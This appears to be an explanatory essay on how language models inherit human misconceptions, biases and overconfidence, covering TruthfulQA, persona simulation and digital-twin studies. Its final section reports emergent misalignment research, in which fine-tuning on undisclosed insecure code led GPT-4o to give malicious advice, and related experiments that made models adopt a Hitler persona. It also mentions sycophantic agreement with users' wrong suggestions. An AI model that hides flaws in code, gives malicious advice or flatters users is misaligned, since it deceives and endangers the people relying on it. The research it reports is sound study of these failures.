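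A model fine-tuned on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The model can outperform the experts at temperature 0 because their wrong answers differ. On a typical question, about 20 experts are right and 80 are wrong. If the 80 spread their answers evenly over 40 wrong names, each wrong name gets only two votes, while the right one gets 20. If the 80 had all learned the same wrong name, it would win by 80 votes to 20. Real people share many misconceptions, so 80% is what a pool can achieve under very favourable conditions.

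Selection can help even when a misconception is common, if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose 10 specialists know the answer to a question and 90 other people share the same false belief about it. If all 100 write about it equally often, the false answer dominates the data. But if every specialist writes about it and only one in 20 of the others does, the data contain 10 true statements for every 4.5 false ones, so the true answer is more common.

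A copy can beat the best expert even at T = 1 if the experts contribute more on the subjects they know best. In a hypothetical example, a chess teacher named Anna gives the right advice 90% of the time on endings and 30% of the time on openings, and another named Ben does the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. But if each writes 80% of the material on their own strong subject, a copy trained on their combined material is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert contributes equally to every question.

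In the simulations, Abreu and colleagues varied how strongly experts kept to the subjects they knew. When there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to those subjects, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, the procedure they describe still creates false facts by random replacement, so the experiment shows the value of having specialists write about their own subjects but is a weaker test of whether this can overcome a misconception that most people share.

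Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's currency. A model trained on both could work out the currency of the person's birthplace. The researchers trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 combinations that individual experts already knew, then tested it on combinations that required two experts' knowledge. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that used no such reasoning. When the model could first write out the intermediate step, such as the country, it got more than 60% right. Each step then required only a fact that one of the experts knew.

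A model that imitates experts can therefore produce a correct statement that none of them ever made. But each premise it used was already somewhere in the data, and a false one would lead to a false conclusion. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery". AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences are an example, since the program found them through search and by learning which games it won.

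## Language models and mistakes that many people share, from 2021

The simulated experts in Abreu's experiments mostly made different mistakes from one another, but people who write on the internet share many mistakes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from text by millions of people, and an error that many of them repeat can become the model's most likely answer.

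Suppose 1,000 people write about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Three hundred write, correctly, that nothing happens. Four hundred write that it causes arthritis, and the other 300 each have a different wrong theory. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the arthritis answer 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and always gives it at a temperature near 0. Lowering the temperature removes the 300 different wrong theories, but it also makes a belief held by a minority of the writers the model's only answer.

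*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tests this on small models trained on mathematical text in which half the answers were correct. The wrong answers followed either one false rule or several different ones.

| False rules in the text | How often the model preferred the correct answer to a false one | Correct answer's share of the probability, against all the false ones |
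|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |

With five false rules, the correct answer was usually more probable than any particular wrong answer, but the wrong answers together were still more probable than the correct one. The variety of errors made the correct answer easier to pick out at a low temperature without making it more probable.

With one false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any of the four sizes tested. They preferred the true answer 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, and this was below 50% mostly because the false answers were slightly shorter. Real misconceptions may be easier to detect than this artificial rule, because they often conflict with other things people write.

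Text also doesn't record beliefs in proportion to how many people hold them. Someone who knows that breaking a mirror doesn't affect their luck rarely has a reason to write about it, while novels, jokes and lists of superstitions mention the seven years of bad luck. A model can therefore learn to repeat a belief that few writers held.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model is likely to give because they are common in its training text. They contrasted these with ordinary failures to learn, such as when they asked GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to multiply 1,241 by 123 and it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learned its training text better should make fewer mistakes like this but produce more imitative falsehoods.

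"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested whether language models repeat common human errors. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

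The models wrote their answers at a temperature of zero, and human judges scored them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided stating anything false, so "no comment" was truthful but not informative. The table shows GPT-3's results with the standard prompt. (Parameters are a model's weights.)

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
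| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Larger models were less truthful, as Lin and colleagues had predicted, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative didn't fall in the same way. Part of the decline in truthfulness came from larger models giving fewer answers that were true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

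Lin and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that put the largest model at a disadvantage. On the 380 questions they hadn't tested on that model, the average truth score fell from .38 to .32 to .26 as the models grew, then rose slightly to .28 for the largest. But in GPT-Neo/J, another family of models, which they hadn't used to choose any questions, truthfulness also fell, from 43.6% for the smallest model to 26.8% for the largest.

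"TruthfulQA" also tested whether confusing wording explained the wrong answers. Larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions made by changing one to three words in each original question. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Both results suggest that the models were repeating misconceptions and were not just confused by the wording.

The human score came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Of those answers, 94% were truthful, and 87% were both truthful and informative. The score therefore measures what a careful person can find out, not what people generally believe.

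The largest GPT-3 model had the best result, answering 58% of questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. But only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the question. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, the same model was truthful 12.5% of the time.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthfulness can vary within one model because truthful writers share some features, untruthful writers share others, and the model learns to recognise which group a text resembles. In support, they found that they could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be truthful before it wrote it. Fine-tuning a model on a set of facts also made it more truthful about topics that the facts didn't cover. If this explanation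 is right, a model can learn both a common misconception and its correction, and later training can make the correction more likely to appear.

### What later training changed

Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning on human ratings or on outcomes. An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports results for four newer models, including three with additional training or tools. Anthropic had trained a model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences and given WebGPT a search engine. All three did better than the original GPT-3. Without the additional training, larger versions of Anthropic's model were still less truthful than smaller ones.

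At first, models improved slowly as they grew. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, though they correctly expected faster improvement in practice. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) note in *Judging by the Cover* that current models approach the human score on a newer version of the test, in which the model chooses between one true answer and one false one. Even models with only pretraining no longer become less truthful as they grow, although post-training still improves their scores substantially.

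One possible reason is that the internet contains corrections as well as misconceptions, and a larger model may be better at learning when each appears. Another is that the test is online. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) detected 47% of the test's questions on the web with their answers. Their detector often missed copies that human checkers found, so the real share may be higher. Across the 12 tests they examined, models tended to score higher on questions available online.

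The multiple-choice versions also have shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree scored 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Several wrong choices were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could rule them out. The test's creators responded with the two-choice version, but Namjoo and colleagues found that a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) could pick the correct answer 68.9% of the time from six features of the wording. The most useful feature was the number of negative words, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no". Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 question pairs that largely removes this clue.

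*HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. TruthfulQA is still the standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and these flaws do little to weaken its main result from 2021, when models had to write answers without seeing any choices. But the flaws make high scores today weaker evidence that a model would avoid a misconception that isn't in any test.

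### Where reasoning biases come from

People also share habits of reasoning that psychologists call cognitive biases. For example, a patient may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Language models often show this framing effect too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether models' biases come from pretraining, from the data used for fine-tuning, or from chance events during fine-tuning.

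The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data and methods. Each model had its own set of instruction data (examples of requests and good responses), which was Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own set and, separately, on the other model's set. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and so produced 12 fine-tuned models.

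They then measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, for instance, one version is a question to a manager about what percentage to allocate for some purpose. The other begins with an extra question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the irrelevant number raises the answer, the model gets a positive bias score, up to 1. A negative score, down to −1, means the answer moved opposite to the expected bias.

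If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share those data should have similar biases, even if they started from different pretrained models. If biases come from pretraining, the pretrained model should matter more. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the 12 models by fine-tuning data and, separately, by pretrained model, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score is near 1 when the groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap.

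| How the models were grouped | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| At random | .014 |
| By fine-tuning data | .028 |
| By pretrained model | .104 |

Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But .104 is still close to zero. On average, two models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart in their biases than two with the same pretraining. Chance also mattered, since some biases almost disappeared with one random seed and were much stronger with another.

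The experiment also compares models fine-tuned on different data, rather than comparing fine-tuned models with ones that weren't fine-tuned. This matters because the biases can be almost absent before fine-tuning. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On invalid arguments, OLMo's score was .00 before its developers fine-tuned it and .53 afterwards, while T5's rose from .03 to .39. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. Their results fit this explanation, but they infer the tendency rather than measure it directly.

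The experiment also doesn't prove that the biases came from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in their architecture as well as their text, so "pretraining" here covers both. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists both human text and architecture as causes of models' biases. For example, many language models process each word using only the words before it. This can make them favour options in certain positions whatever text they learned from, so they can have a bias that resembles a human one without inheriting it from people.

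Later work suggests that post-training contributes more than the grouping results alone might imply. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes deep bias, which was mostly in place after pretraining, from shallow bias, which grew at each later stage. The total proportion of bias was 35.8% after fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable results.

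*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how often a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, changes a model's response. In four of the five model families studied, the pretrained model changed its answer only 0.2% to 4% as often as the post-trained version did. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion therefore seems to depend heavily on post-training. But the paper notes that post-training may change how models use context in general, so pretrained models could change their answers less often partly because what the user wrote affects them less.

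A comparison model untouched by post-training can be hard to find. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A model trained on such data can pick up habits from earlier models as well as from people.

### Biases that models don't share with people

Models don't reproduce every human bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that some intuitive errors that older GPT models made became weaker or disappeared in ChatGPT. Post-training can evidently remove biases as well as add them.

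In Itzhak's study, two models that both learned from human text sometimes had opposite biases. After its original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −.13 on the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a guaranteed outcome compared with a very likely one, while T5 scored .17. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo scored −.32 and T5 scored .50. OLMo's negative scores are the reverse of what psychologists find in people.

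*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and analysed more than 2.8 million responses. Depending on the model and test, 18% to 57% of responses were consistent with the bias being tested. Two models that reason at length before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than the others but had no similar advantage on the other biases.

A model may also avoid a bias on a familiar puzzle but show it on a new one. Psychology textbooks print the classic experiments with explanations of the mistake, so a model can learn the right answer without learning to reason correctly about new cases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* notes that a bias developers have reduced in one context often returns in another. Tests with new scenarios, such as the ones Itzhak and colleagues used, are therefore more informative than the original puzzles.

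### Overconfidence

A language model can express confidence through the internal probability it gives each possible answer, or by writing something like "I'm 90% sure".

As with the physicist's copy, a language model's internal probabilities estimate what people would write. On exam questions, they can also be good estimates of what is true, because text that contains an exam question and its answer usually has the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that, before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions. On questions about a common misconception, such as the one about cracking knuckles, a model's probabilities can fail to match its accuracy.

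When a model states its confidence in words, it is also predicting text. People write "I'm 90% sure" far more often than "I'm 57% sure", so a model trained on their writing can learn to produce the first phrase even when its chance of being right is closer to 57%. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that models tended to state high, round percentages and proposed that the models were imitating how people express confidence.

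Training on human ratings can change both kinds of confidence. In the usual method, developers reward answers that raters like but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If an answer originally had probability p and its expected rating is r, the ideal result of this training is a new probability proportional to

p·e^(r/β),

where a smaller β allows the model to change more.

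Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and that on questions like this one A is right 60% of the time and B is right the rest of the time. If raters always give the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0, the expected ratings are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B changes from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the probability of A rises to about 92%. The model now answers correctly about 58% of the time instead of 52%, but its probability for A, which used to match how often A is right, is now much too high. Lowering the temperature would have a similar effect on accuracy and calibration, so this can happen even when every rating is correct.

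OpenAI reported a change in this direction for GPT-4, whose probabilities matched its accuracy considerably less well after post-training. Raters can also affect a model's wording. If a model is equally likely to phrase the same facts confidently or cautiously, and raters score the confident version 0.1 higher, the same formula makes it use the confident version about 73% of the time.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that models trained on human ratings were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers used their internal probabilities. But stated confidence can still be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated how often it was right, and that people with similar accuracy were much less overconfident. Models that imitate people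 may therefore become more overconfident than the people they imitate, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra overconfidence came from human text and how much from post-training.

### Advice that avoids the real problem

Rogers and Teehankee (2025), in *Misaligned from Within*, argue that models also pick up a more elaborate human fault. They draw on action science, which studies the difference between the principles people claim to follow and the ones that guide what they do. For example, a manager may say she welcomes criticism but run meetings so that no one can question her plans. Action scientists call such defensive behaviour "Model 1". It prevents double-loop learning, in which people question their goals and assumptions instead of only adjusting their methods.

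Rogers and Teehankee did a detailed case study of a language model's advice as a human resources consultant. They conclude that the advice looked professional but reinforced unproductive ways of solving problems and made deeper learning harder. If models generally behave like this, they may have learned something like the physicist's resistance to new ideas from ordinary workplace writing, without anyone training them on a stubborn expert.

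One case study is very limited evidence for that. It can show that a model sometimes gives defensive advice, but not how often, why, or whether a human consultant would have done better. A model might avoid challenging a manager because the people in its training text avoided it, or because raters preferred agreeable answers during post-training. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by giving the same workplace problems to human consultants and to models before and after post-training, then having judges score the advice without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

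A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona examined workplace advice from several models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models favoured answers that matched popular management buzzwords over answers that suited the situation, a tendency the researchers named "trendslop". This would be expected if models repeat the most common advice in their training text regardless of the details. But the finding only partly supports Rogers and Teehankee, because a preference for fashionable advice can lead a model to recommend a new idea too readily as well as to defend an old one.

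## Language models speaking as a particular person, from 2022

Whether a language model repeats a misconception can depend on the kind of writer it imitates. It may recommend a useless remedy when it writes as a folk healer and reject the same remedy when it writes an encyclopedia entry. Users can also ask it to write as a real person, and companies now sell models built to answer as particular people. A model that imitates an expert might reproduce her own mistakes, or only the mistakes that people like her are assumed to make.

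### How a model settles on a character

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a writer known as Janus published an essay called *Simulators*. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike. One model can continue a scientist's words, a liar's words or a railway timetable, depending on the text it starts from. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued that language models do not fit the categories earlier writers on AI safety had discussed: agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions.

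*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role play by an improviser rather than by an actor who has studied the part. The paper's example is the game of 20 questions. The person answering normally thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a model doesn't choose one and only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all the answers. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well.

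If a physicist never wrote about a certain theory, a model imitating her may generate one reply against the theory and another in favor of it, and both can be consistent with everything she did write. An investigator who saw only one reply could mistake an arbitrary choice for one of her errors.

One way to write this down is to treat the model's answer as a weighted average over the characters c that fit the text so far:

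P(answer | text) = the sum over c of P(c | text) × P(answer | c).

Suppose a user types only the physicist's name and asks about the theory she rejected. Three characters fit the prompt: the woman who wrote her papers, who calls the theory false 95% of the time; a caricature from the anecdotes about her, who always calls it false; and a present-day physicist with her name, who calls it false 2% of the time. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, the persona calls the theory false about 59% of the time. If the user adds several of her papers and the weights become 80%, 15% and 5%, the figure rises to about 91%. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that a model contains a list of characters, so the formula only describes the model's behaviour.

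Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, apply the idea to everyday chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users normally talk to. If they are right, a chatbot speaking as the physicist may be giving the Assistant's impression of her.

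They also compare the model to an author. If a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. An error in a persona's reply can likewise come from the person being imitated or from the model. This makes the theory hard to test with mistakes, because one that a person might make counts as successful simulation and a strange one, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, counts as a limit on the model's abilities. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour their theory explains.

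### Two predictions about a persona's errors

If a language model imitates a person the way a good author writes a character, it should repeat the person's real mistakes, because pretraining trained it to predict that person's wrong claims in the same way as the right ones.

Alternatively, the persona may make stereotyped mistakes and avoid many of the person's real ones. Most people leave little text about what they get wrong, so the model has to rely on what people of their age, job or politics are usually like. The model also has information that the character lacks. To repeat the physicist's error, it has to hold back a correct answer that post-training rewarded it for giving, and whenever it fails to do so, the persona doesn't reproduce her error.

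Testing these predictions requires questions that the person got wrong, and comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose 20 people in 100 fall for a trick question. If the personas of 20 other people in the group fall for it, the average is right but no persona has reproduced its person's error. Counting how often personas agree with the people they imitate would give higher scores to personas that never fell for the trick, as it did to chess copies that never blundered.

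### Prompts, interviews and surveys

The easiest way to build a persona is to name or describe the person in the prompt. Developers can also give the model a record of the person to read before each question, such as an interview transcript or survey answers, or fine-tune the model on the person's writing.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts and records for 1,052 US adults. Each person spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered surveys and played economic games. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each participant. The table shows how often different methods matched a person's answers on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

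| Basis for the answer | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Persona from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Persona from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Persona from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% |
| Persona from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The self-description and the demographic details were barely more useful than giving everyone the most common answer. An interview added about 9 percentage points.

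Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. When the model was given a person's interview and survey, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version fine-tuned with only demographic details reached 62.2%. Training on other people's answers therefore helped the model use a person's interview and survey, but didn't make up for leaving them out.

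Accounts of the original 2024 results, such as *Identity from the Outside* (2026), give a higher figure of 85% for personas built from interviews, and about 70% for those built from demographic details. The researchers normalised these figures by dividing the personas' accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On the current figures, the interview persona would score 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or about 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%.

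The survey mostly covers opinions on topics such as politics and religion, so it doesn't measure errors. The economic games come closer to measuring them, because people often don't make the choice that would earn them the most. In the games, giving the personas interviews and surveys didn't make them more accurate. Their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for personas given demographic details. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The personas leaned towards the choices that earned the most money, and fine-tuning didn't correct this.

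Someone who gives money to a stranger may have miscalculated or may have wanted to be kind, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same argument about behaviour in general.

### The mega-study of digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a specific person after reading a large amount of information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They invited these people to join 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

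They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range, so its accuracy is .833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each outcome. The main results used GPT-4.1.

| What the model read about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
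| No model, random answers | .629 | .00 |
| Nothing | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| The full record | .748 | .20 |

The full record made almost no difference to accuracy once the model had the demographic facts. It improved the correlation, but a correlation of .20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

Peng and colleagues use the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7 to show how the two measures can diverge. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but in the right order. Comparing the twins of two experts could therefore show which expert is more prone to an error without showing how prone either is.

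Park's 2024 interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. That figure can be high even if every persona gives the same popular answers. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, which tests whether a twin resembles its own person more than it resembles other people. They also objected that, without public data, nobody could check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The current version of Park's study describes a procedure for removing overlapping questions.

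The twins fit the second prediction in two ways. First, they were stereotyped. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were .25 of the scale away from the person's but only .13 away from those of a persona with the same demographic details. Second, the twins drew on knowledge that the model had and the people lacked, and they tended to show perfect knowledge in studies with factual questions.

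The twins didn't show the default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a new experiment, but they showed it strongly in a well-known published one. Peng and colleagues think that the published result probably influenced the twins' answers. If so, a persona can display a bias because psychologists have written about it, whether or not the person it imitates has that bias.

Changing the underlying model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried several newer models and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' original answers. Ordinary GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 produced the highest correlation, .23.

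Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur (2025), a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Twins based on Centaur did worse than twins based on GPT, even though Centaur seems well suited to predicting errors because its training data include people's bad choices as well as their good ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama model or the way they formatted the questions may be responsible. Another possible reason is that Centaur's data cover many people but don't follow each of them through many different studies. A model can learn from such data how people usually go wrong, but little about how one person's errors on different problems are related.

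### Biases that the twins lacked

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested for errors more directly. They used the same public records to build twins with six models, then gave the twins 17 classic tasks on judgment and decision-making. The human participants had shown 16 biases as a group. Twins based on DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of these, while twins based on each of the other five models reproduced 5 to 7.

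In the anchoring task, people estimate how many countries Africa has after seeing an irrelevant number. Twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whatever number they were shown. Another task tests omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. In its scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models had refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

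A third task involves guessing a series of random outcomes, one of which is more common. The best strategy is to guess the more common outcome every time. Only 30% of people did this, but every model did.

The twins were also poor at predicting who would make a mistake, even when they reproduced a bias in the group as a whole. Correlations between twins and people on single questions were mostly below .30, and on about half of the tasks the twins did no better than chance.

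Some twins made errors that the people they imitated did not. People are often more willing to continue with something because they have already paid for it. On a task that tests this "sunk cost" effect, twins based on all but one of the models showed the opposite tendency.

These results count against the first prediction for members of the public, whose mistakes nobody has written about. They are weaker evidence about a famous scientist, because her errors may appear in biographies and in other scientists' rebuttals, where a model can learn them as facts about her.

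A persona can also make a model's reasoning worse when it isn't based on a record of a real person. Dash and colleagues (2025) had language models assess evidence under political and demographic personas. On gun control, models with political personas were more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the right conclusion suited their persona's side. People also make this error, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The personas represented types of people, so the models reproduced an error associated with a group. A model may be able to take a character's side on a disputed question even if it can't imitate someone who doesn't know how many countries Africa has.

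### The model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writing of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had published enough to make this possible. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four replies from the model to each. Twenty-five experts on his work then tried to pick his answer from the five.

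The experts picked out Dennett's own reply 51% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to succeed 80% of the time. On average, the experts chose each machine reply about 12% of the time.

The study measured how closely the machine's replies resembled Dennett's. Nobody scored whether the answers were true, and philosophers would have disagreed about the scores. A reply could have fooled the experts whether it repeated one of Dennett's mistakes or avoided it. The experts also had to judge by their own idea of Dennett, which favours replies that fit his reputation. For two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's replies more often than Dennett's own answer.

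Researchers could test for inherited errors by choosing a mistake that the philosopher later admitted, training the model without that mistake or anything written about it, and seeing whether the model makes it anyway.

### When a narrow lesson changes the whole character

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour shown in the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without disclosing them to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who worked on this study and *TruthfulQA*, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the finding surprised most researchers.

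The effect disappeared when the examples contained secure code. It mostly disappeared when the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class. The persona selection model accounts for both results. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a stranger's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but someone who provides them to a teacher who asks is being helpful. Evans adds that a character who is malicious about code and kind about everything else would be very strange, and that the pretraining data would contain few like it.

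Marks and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Adjusting the pattern could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model already contained.

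In late 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues reported another example, which they had found by accident. They fine-tuned models to answer requests for a bird's name with names that were common in the nineteenth century but are now obsolete. Some of the models then behaved as if they were living in that century. When asked for a recent invention, a model might name the electric telegraph. Marks and colleagues mention another reply that gave the number of US states as 38. The models also sometimes expressed nineteenth-century beliefs about gender.

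These models had learned modern facts but answered as a character who hadn't, whereas a vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. Evans says the effect isn't fully reliable, and the researchers don't yet understand why it occurs in only some models.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 harmless details about someone's life and tastes, such as a fondness for Wagner. Together the details fitted Adolf Hitler, but none named him. The model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the examples. The method also worked for US presidents, including some who appear much less often in online text.

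This is the best evidence here for the first prediction, at least for famous people. The model must have learned Hitler's political views in pretraining, and fine-tuning on the 90 details was enough to make it express them. Likewise, fine-tuning a model on a well-known physicist's letters could make it repeat errors of hers that appear nowhere in the letters. The model could also draw on false stories that people have written about her.

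### Training on an expert's mistakes

If training on a reply makes a model more like the sort of person who would give it, then training on an expert's mistakes can change the model's general competence. Suppose the odds before fine-tuning are 99 to 1 that the model is imitating a careful physicist rather than a careless one. The careful physicist gets 5% of her answers wrong and the careless one 50%, so each mistake in the training examples multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten. The probability that the physicist is careless rises to about 9% after one mistake, 50% after two and 91% after three.

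Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the physicist is careful by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. Adding ten correct answers to the three mistakes would reduce the probability that the physicist is careless to less than 2%.

Real training won't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows why the choice of examples could matter. An archive that contains the physicist's mistakes in their natural proportion suggests a good physicist who is sometimes wrong, while a set of examples selected to teach the copy her typical errors suggests a worse one. A copy trained on the selected examples may then make mistakes in subjects that she understood well. Such training may also affect more than competence, since Evans reports that fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to mathematics questions can cause emergent misalignment, even when the answers show no malice.

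Mistakes that all come from one bias might have a narrower effect, though none of these experiments tested this. People have written a great deal about brilliant scientists with a single blind spot, so that character should be more common in a model's training data than a kind person who sabotages code.

Adding correct answers can also limit the problem to some topics without removing it. Evans describes a model that his group trained mostly on normal recipes, but with a harmful ingredient in every fish dish. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. If most of the physicist's mistakes concern friction, a copy of her might become unreliable about anything related to friction, including the parts she got right.

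The bird names suggest that even correct statements can cause errors. A physicist who trained in the 1920s might have kept the vocabulary of her youth while accepting later discoveries. A copy that learned this vocabulary might answer like a physicist of the 1920s and reject those discoveries. Removing her mistakes from the examples wouldn't prevent this. Traits can also pass between related models through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

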